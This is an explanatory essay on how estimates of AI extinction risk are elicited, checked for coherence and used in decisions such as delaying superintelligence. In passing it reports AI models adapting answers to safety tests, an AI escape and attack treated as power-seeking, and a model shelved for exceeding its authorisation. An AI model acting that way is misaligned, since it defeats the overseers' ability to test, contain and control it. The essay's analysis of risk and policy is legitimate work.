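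A question is useful if its answer is uncertain and would change the estimate. The study combines both properties in a single figure, the question's information value. For example, one superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of some part of ordinary life, such as by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for a year. If that happened, the forecaster's estimated chance of extinction would rise from 0.1% to 10%.

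If it didn't happen, the estimate would have to fall a little, so that the two possibilities still averaged 0.1%:

(0.1% − 0.5% × 10%) / 99.5% ≈ 0.05%

The next step measures the size of each change. For a move from an old probability *b* to a new one *a*, the measure, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

*D* = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

It comes to 0.367 for the rise to 10% and 0.00015 for the fall to 0.05%. Weighting each by its probability gives the information value:

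0.005 × 0.367 + 0.995 × 0.00015 ≈ 0.002

To make this value easier to interpret, the study divides it by the highest value any question could have, which is the value of learning whether extinction happens. For a forecaster who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1%, that maximum is about 0.0079. The result is 25%, so learning the question's answer would remove, on average, a quarter of this forecaster's uncertainty about extinction.

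That very high figure made the question the superforecasters' most informative one for 2030, with an average of 3.6%. The other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5%. With so few people, one unusual opinion can determine the ranking.

The questions for 2030 were still about nine times as informative to the superforecasters, on average, as popular AI questions from public forecasting sites. A well-known question about language models playing chess had an information value of almost zero. The experts and superforecasters also differed on which questions were informative. The most informative question for the experts was whether aligned AGI would still not exist in 2070. Its information value averaged 14.7% for the experts but only 0.4% for the superforecasters, since the superforecasters tended to learn more from concrete harm. A single event is therefore unlikely to settle the disagreement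 between the two groups.

Events have probably answered two of the shortlisted questions already, though a strict judge could disagree. One asked whether a leading developer's AI would behave deceptively by 2030. The answer is yes if a developer publicly reports such behavior in one of its best models, and OpenAI's statement that its newer models adapt their answers to safety tests probably qualifies. The other asked whether, by 2050, developers would try to disable an expensive AI of their own after it sought power, for instance by hacking or by getting around limits on its activities. The attack on Hugging Face and the September escape fit that description of power-seeking. OpenAI stopped the training run in which the escape happened, but stopping a run may not count as disabling a system. The question about people shut out of ordinary life remains open.

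These answers let us check whether the forecasters have changed their estimates as they said they would. The superforecasters had said that, on average, a yes to the deception question would multiply their estimates of the probability of extinction by 3.2, and a yes to the power-seeking question by 2.4. The experts gave 1.1 and 1.4. A superforecaster who accepts both answers but hasn't changed their estimate should explain why. They may have a good reason, since the predicted change was an average over all the ways the answer could be yes, and a developer's report about behavior in a test is one of the mildest. The expert who suggested the deception question had in mind a deployed system that did something bad on purpose. Forecasters also shouldn't multiply 3.2 by 2.4, because someone who has seen one of these events should be less surprised by the other.

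Some of the forecasters did change their estimates, although not because of these events. Seven superforecasters gave their estimates again in early 2024, about seven months after the main survey. Five hadn't changed them, one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4%, and another from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether news about AI or thinking through scenarios caused the increases. If thinking through scenarios alone can quadruple an estimate, the original estimate can't have been very firm.

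### Expecting to change one's mind

Participants in that study often contradicted themselves at first, for example by giving a total risk of extinction lower than the risk from a single path to it. Checking for such contradictions requires no facts about AI and can be done immediately.

The calculation of information value relied on the general rule that today's estimate must equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities. In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith applies the rule to people who aren't very worried now but expect to be once they see much more powerful AI up close. If they know they will be more worried later, and think that worry will be justified, they should be more worried today.

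Consider someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 5%. She thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will do most AI research by 2028, and says that her estimate would then be 20%. Otherwise it would be 2%. Her expected future estimate is

0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2% = 12.8%

which doesn't agree with her 5%. The test doesn't show which number is wrong. She could raise today's estimate to 12.8%, cut the chance of automated research from 60% to about 17%, or decide that automated research would only bring her to 7%. But she can't keep all four numbers.

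The test can find errors in pessimists' estimates as well as optimists'. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of a bad outcome at 50% but expects that better safety research will probably lower his estimate to 10%. To be consistent, he must also think his estimate could rise enough to balance that fall. If he gives the fall a 75% chance, his estimate in the other cases would have to average 170%, which is impossible, so he should lower his 50% now.

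It is fine to expect an estimate to move in one direction *most of the time*. People who insure their houses against fire usually find at the end of the year that the house hasn't burned down, but that doesn't mean they were wrong to worry. Similarly, people who survive a period of extinction risk should expect their estimates to fall. Suppose the risk over ten years is 10%, and half of it comes in the first five. Anyone alive after five years faces a remaining risk of (10% − 5%)/95%, or about 5.3%, if nothing else has changed. The average across all outcomes is still 10%, because the probability has risen to 100% in the 5% of cases where extinction has happened.

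A record of past revisions can reveal the same fault. If upward and downward revisions are equally likely, the chance of five upward ones in a row is only 1 in 32, so someone who has made five should ask whether they can already predict the sixth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that expected arrival dates for AGI have moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. In the survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. One such shift could come from new evidence, but a long series of them suggests that forecasters keep reacting to news they should partly have expected.

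Coherence is only a minimum requirement, since a person can give an estimate of 0.001% or 99% without contradicting themselves. Checking for it is most useful for finding people who haven't yet decided what they think.

### What markets could reveal

Investors have money at stake, so market prices might contain information that surveys lack. People have less reason to save if they expect that they will soon die or that AI will soon make them much richer. If many investors held either belief, borrowers would have to offer more to attract savings, and long-term interest rates after inflation would rise. Low rates would therefore be some evidence that investors expect neither disaster nor an enormous boom. High rates would be little evidence of danger, because either expectation could raise them. A 10% risk would also add only about one percentage point to annual rates, as in the earlier loan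 example, and government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily hide an effect that small.

Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, are poorly suited to estimating the risk of extinction. A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worth nothing even to someone certain of extinction, because nobody will be there to pay or collect. A contract that pays $1 if people are alive in 2036 pays in every case where money is of any use, so it should trade close to $1 (less interest) whether the risk of extinction by then is 0.1% or 50%.

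Markets can price events that leave people alive to collect their winnings, such as an AI accident that kills a thousand people by 2030. To get from that price to a probability of extinction, a forecaster still has to estimate how likely extinction is given such an accident. Governments also can't easily use markets to choose policies. Karger and colleagues point out that people might forecast more COVID-19 deaths in a world with a mask mandate than in one without, because governments are more likely to order masks when many people are dying. A market might likewise show a higher risk of catastrophe if governments pause AI, even if every trader thinks a pause would help.

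### A checklist for someone else's number

An estimate can pass all of these checks and still be wrong, but one that fails several deserves little weight.

1. **What would count?** The outcome, date and conditions should be clear enough for two strangers to agree whether a given future fits.
2. **Does it fit the person's other numbers?** A risk by 2050 can't be lower than the same risk by 2030, and the risk of extinction through an AI takeover can't exceed the risk of a takeover.
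3. **Where did it start?** If it began with past events, someone should be able to say why those events and not others, and what the closest rival class would have given.
4. **If it came from a chain of steps, is each probability conditional on the earlier ones?** There should also be some allowance for routes outside the chain.
5. **How much of it is borrowed?** A figure that mostly reflects published surveys or the views of colleagues isn't a separate opinion.
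6. **Which of the person's forecasts have already been settled?** Forecasts about AI count for more than forecasts about elections, and forecasts of how people respond to accidents may count for more than forecasts of test scores.
7. **What would change it, and by how much?** Someone who can't name any event that would move the number is reporting an attitude. If a named event has already happened, the number should have moved.
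8. **What does the person expect to think in two years?** If the answer is "something much higher" or "something much lower", the estimate is out of date already.
9. **Would the person have said the same thing if the truth were different?** A chip maker's reassurance and a campaigner's alarm both need reasons that stand without the speaker.
10. **Would a reader accept the same method if it had given the opposite answer?** Anyone who dismisses a 30% estimate because nobody can verify it has to dismiss a 0.1% estimate for the same reason.

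## Using the estimate in a decision

An estimate can pass every item on that checklist and still be of little use to a government. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers at all. They made their case in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They republished it in 2026 because talk of p(doom) had come to drive public debate and, in their view, the estimates had not become more rigorous.

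### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to persuade a skeptic that a probability is right. One is to count past cases, but in their view no suitable reference class exists. Another is to calculate the probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory covers AI progress or how governments will respond to it.

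The last way is to trust the forecaster's judgment, which requires a track record. But ordinary track records can't show skill with very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a hundred million scored questions to detect a forecaster who never gives a probability below 1%, however unlikely the event.

Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that a government that restricts people owes them reasons they can examine. For example, a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download would harm the companies and researchers who use them. "Experts say 10%" is a poor justification if the experts can't explain how they arrived at that number. They don't object to forecasting as research, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.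 They reject restrictions on AI development and think such restrictions would probably increase the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that politicians understand the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which is about a thousand times the level they would call optimistic.

Harford has a different objection, which would apply even to an accurate forecast. He describes planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They never seriously asked whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles, so they wouldn't have known what to build even with a perfect forecast. He wonders whether swapping p(doom) estimates is a way to avoid discussing how to prevent a disaster.

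The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that panic over the forecasts increases the risk, since frightened people may hand power to whoever promises safety. She also compared technology executives to bankers before the 2008 financial crisis, who gambled more with other people's lives than with their own. Even so, she writes in her book that the superforecasters' low estimates are probably nearer the truth than one group's estimate of 30.5%.

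### Replies to the case

Refusing to use a probability doesn't remove it from the decision. Suppose a measure would cost $100 billion and halve the risk of extinction, and a government values each life at $1 million. The loss of 8.2 billion people would then count as $8.2 quadrillion, and the measure is worth its cost if the risk is above

$100 billion / (0.5 × $8.2 quadrillion) ≈ 0.002%

If the government turns the measure down on these terms, it is acting as if the risk is below about 1 in 40,000 or the measure wouldn't halve the risk. Either assumption needs justifying, just as a 10% estimate does.

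AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a similar reply to a later paper by Narayanan and Kapoor. That paper calls a risk "speculative" if further research might show that it is zero, and it counts AI takeover as speculative but not nuclear war. The reply points out that forecasters also disagree strongly about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of one by 2050 below 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. The reply also notes that in early 2020 some people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative to prepare for. It argues that being very uncertain about a risk does not justify acting as if one were certain of safety.

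COVID-19 is a favorable example for this argument, since many other feared disasters never happened and people had seen pandemics before. But the general point still holds, and it applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendation. In a comment on the original essay, published in the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident that restrictions would raise the risk if nobody can estimate it. He agreed that policies should suit a range of estimates, but thought the range should include the possibility that the risk is high.

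Words are also a poor substitute for numbers. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, had meant about 65%, but when he asked his colleagues, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Similarly, if Khan had said only that she was a techno-optimist, readers would not have learned that she saw about a one-in-seven chance of doom.

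A rough range may be enough for a decision if the same measures are worthwhile at both ends of it. A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that a 2% risk of extinction and a 17% risk call for very similar policies, because either would justify a large effort to reduce it. That holds for measures with small drawbacks, but not for one whose drawbacks are justified at a 17% risk and not at 2%.

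Several parts of the objection still hold. Nobody has measured these probabilities, and a survey average without reasons can't justify a costly law. A policy that makes sense at 8% but not at 5% relies on precision that no forecaster has. Harford is also right that nobody can decide what to do from a p(doom) alone.

### What a year's delay has to achieve

To choose an action, people need to know how much it would change the probability of a good outcome. A reader of AI as Normal Technology gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If people were sure to deflect it, the chance of disaster would be close to zero, but that wouldn't be a reason to cancel the deflection. Low estimates of AI risk may likewise assume that governments will act, so they don't show that action is unnecessary.

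A delay in building superintelligence is the most discussed action, and its largest cost may be the deaths that superintelligence could have prevented. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent them all from the day it arrived, a year's delay would cost about 60 million lives. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion people now alive. Counting only them, the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by

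60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points

The 60 million is a maximum, because even a superintelligence would need time to develop treatments and get them to everyone. If it prevented only half the deaths in its first year, a cut of less than 0.4 points would be enough.

The starting risk matters because a delay can't remove more risk than there is. To prevent as many deaths as it causes, a year's delay has to remove about 7% of the risk if the risk starts at 10%, and nearly three-quarters of it if the risk starts at 1%. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, a year's delay would cause more deaths than it prevented even if it removed the risk completely.

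A delay can be worthwhile even if it will probably fail, as Larsen and Dean expect theirs to. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the delay would only need to lower it to about 9.3% to be worthwhile.

### Bostrom's timing paper

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. He considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. When the choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching gives people more expected years of life if the risk of extinction, *x*, satisfies

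(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

so any risk below about 97% is worth taking. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit falls to 33%.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a life of 1,400 years at 35 times a life of 40. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, and some of his later models account for this reluctance. The choice is also rarely between building superintelligence now and never building it, so most of the paper is about how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk.

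In its tables, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year and recommends launching at once if the initial risk is 5%, waiting about eight months if it is 20%, and waiting 9.4 years if it is 50%.

The shorter waits are probably much too short. To get an average of 40 more years from a constant death rate, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40, or 2.5% of the population, dies each year. But the 62 million people who actually die each year are only about 0.76% of the population, because most people alive are far from old. His model therefore makes the first years of waiting more than three times as costly as they would be. With 0.76% in the same formula, the best wait at a 20% risk goes from eight months to about 11 years. (The true answer is somewhat lower, since more of today's population will die each year as it ages.)

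His practical advice depends less on this assumption. He suggests moving quickly until AI is capable enough to be dangerous, then pausing briefly before full deployment, because researchers will learn most about safety once they can study the actual system. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, and a delay that increases the risk has no break-even point. Work could move to less careful developers or into secret military projects, and computing hardware could keep improving, so that AI advances explosively when the pause ends.

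Bostrom says the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Haggstrom, who reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. In the online discussion of the paper, a critic expected people to quote its surgery comparison as a general case for acceleration and forget the assumptions behind it. The reply was that ethics is complicated, so it helps to work out one view at a time, even one that nobody should adopt alone. That defence is fair, but it doesn't protect against the misuse the critic described.

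### Counting future generations

Delay is easier to justify if future people count. Suppose that a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that each counts as much as someone alive today. The 60 million deaths are then a far smaller share of what extinction would destroy. To make up for them, a year's delay has to cut the risk by only about 0.006 percentage points, less than a hundredth of the earlier figure.

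Delay has another drawback on this view, because something else might destroy humanity while people wait for a superintelligence that could have prevented it. If other causes carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would remove that risk, a year's delay has to cut the risk from AI by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compares these two dangers and finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warns that people who care only about their own survival should accept even larger risks. A company's leaders could therefore agree with everyone else about the probabilities and still want to launch sooner than would be best for humanity.

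Many governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. A forecaster can't tell them how much weight to give these people, but can show how much the choice changes the break-even point.

### Small changes and enormous stakes

To explain why mathematicians might work on AI safety, Gowers calculates that if they reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This is 0.1% of 8.2 billion, so the 0.1% has to mean a tenth of a percentage point. If the risk is 10% and mathematicians remove 0.1% of that risk, the expected number of lives saved is only 820,000.

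The usual objection is that nobody has measured the 0.1%. If the true effect is a thousandth of that, the calculation gives about 8,000 lives, and if the work helps developers build dangerous systems sooner, the result is negative. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an eternity in hell is reason enough to believe in God. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that almost any sacrifice looks acceptable when weighed against extinction.

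A chance of 1 in 1,000 is not tiny in Pascal's sense, since people wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks. But almost any group can claim a chance that large. If the total risk is 10%, at most 100 projects can each remove 0.1 percentage points, so if 500 projects claim to do so, most of them must be wrong.

How accurate the estimate needs to be depends on how much would be lost by acting on it. The world loses little if a few hundred mathematicians change fields, so the change could be worthwhile even if Gowers's figure is a thousand times too high. Somebody who uses the same calculation to justify closing an industry needs much better evidence for the 0.1%.

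### Risk limits in other industries

Regulators in other fields set limits on catastrophic risk. American and European aviation rules require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one accident that seriously damages the reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in guidance it first wrote for nuclear power stations, treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industry may impose on a member of the public, and regards 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

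The British limit is the easiest to apply to AI. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's yearly risk is simply its yearly probability. If the risk is spread evenly over the years, three of the earlier estimates compare with the limit like this:

| Estimate of extinction from AI | Risk per year | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 10% within a decade | 1 in 95 | About 100 times the limit |
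| AI experts in 2022, 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | About four times the limit |
| Superforecasters in 2022, 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | About half the limit |

A regulator who adopted this limit would still have to decide whose estimate to believe. Aviation regulators have better evidence. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours (about 114,000 years), but engineers can measure how often its parts fail and calculate the risk for the whole aircraft. Airliners also fly tens of millions of hours a year, so crashes would soon reveal a badly wrong calculation. Regulators can check the nuclear benchmark too. At least five large power reactors have melted down in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years, so reactors as a group have missed the American benchmark.

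A limit on risk can determine who has the burden of proof, even when nobody can measure the risk. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, must show that a new model is safe before it carries passengers. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on those who want to restrict AI, because restrictions take away freedom. But a company that builds superintelligence imposes a risk on billions of people who never agreed to it, so it has to justify doing so as well.

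Homeland Security Newswire says that those who warn of catastrophe need extraordinary evidence. Its example is from 1942, when physicists working on the atomic bomb feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and their calculations showed that it couldn't. The example also supports asking AI developers for evidence of safety, since the physicists looked for such evidence before anyone tested the bomb. But the physicists had a theory that could provide it, and AI developers don't, so a strict duty to prove that superintelligence is safe would amount to a ban until somebody found such a theory.

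Limits are more practical when they apply to something measurable, such as how often an AI agent exceeds its authorisation in tests. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over a fault of this kind. Meeting such a limit wouldn't show that the risk of extinction was low, but a regulator could at least enforce it.

### Finding where the choice flips

A decision-maker can avoid needing an exact p(doom) by working backwards from the choice. She first names the action and what would happen without it. She then estimates what the action costs and what share of the risk it would remove. The probability at which the choice flips is

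cost / (what extinction would destroy × share of the risk removed)

The action is worthwhile if the risk is above this probability. The table uses lives for the cost and counts only people alive today. Its last three rows use assumed shares, and its first two come from Bostrom's comparison between launching now and never:

| Action | Assumption | Choice flips at a risk of |
|---|---|---|
| Never build superintelligence | Success would raise life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years | 97% |
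| Never build superintelligence | Success would raise it from 40 to 60 years | 33% |
| Delay by one year | Removes a hundredth of the risk | 73% |
| Delay by one year | Removes a tenth of the risk | 7.3% |
| A precaution that causes a week's delay | Removes a twentieth of the risk | 0.3% |

She then asks whether the evidence puts the risk clearly above or below the 97% threshold. In the adversarial collaboration, the typical skeptic gave 0.12% and the typical concerned participant 20%. Both are far below the threshold, so if Bostrom's assumptions about longer lives are right, neither estimate supports a permanent ban for the sake of people alive today.

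The risk at which the week-long precaution becomes worthwhile lies between the two estimates, but very close to the skeptics'. Someone who gives the concerned group only a 1% chance of being right, and the skeptics a 99% chance, has a weighted average estimate of about 0.32%, which is enough to justify the precaution.

The year's delay is harder to judge. If it would remove a tenth of the risk, it is worthwhile only for someone who gives the concerned group more than about a 36% chance of being right, and reasonable people's estimates are both above and below that. If it would remove only a hundredth, almost nobody's estimate is high enough to justify it. A government would learn more by studying what a delay would achieve than by commissioning another survey of p(doom). In the meantime, it could set up the inspections of computing power that a delay would require, so that it can still choose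 a delay if the evidence becomes clearer.
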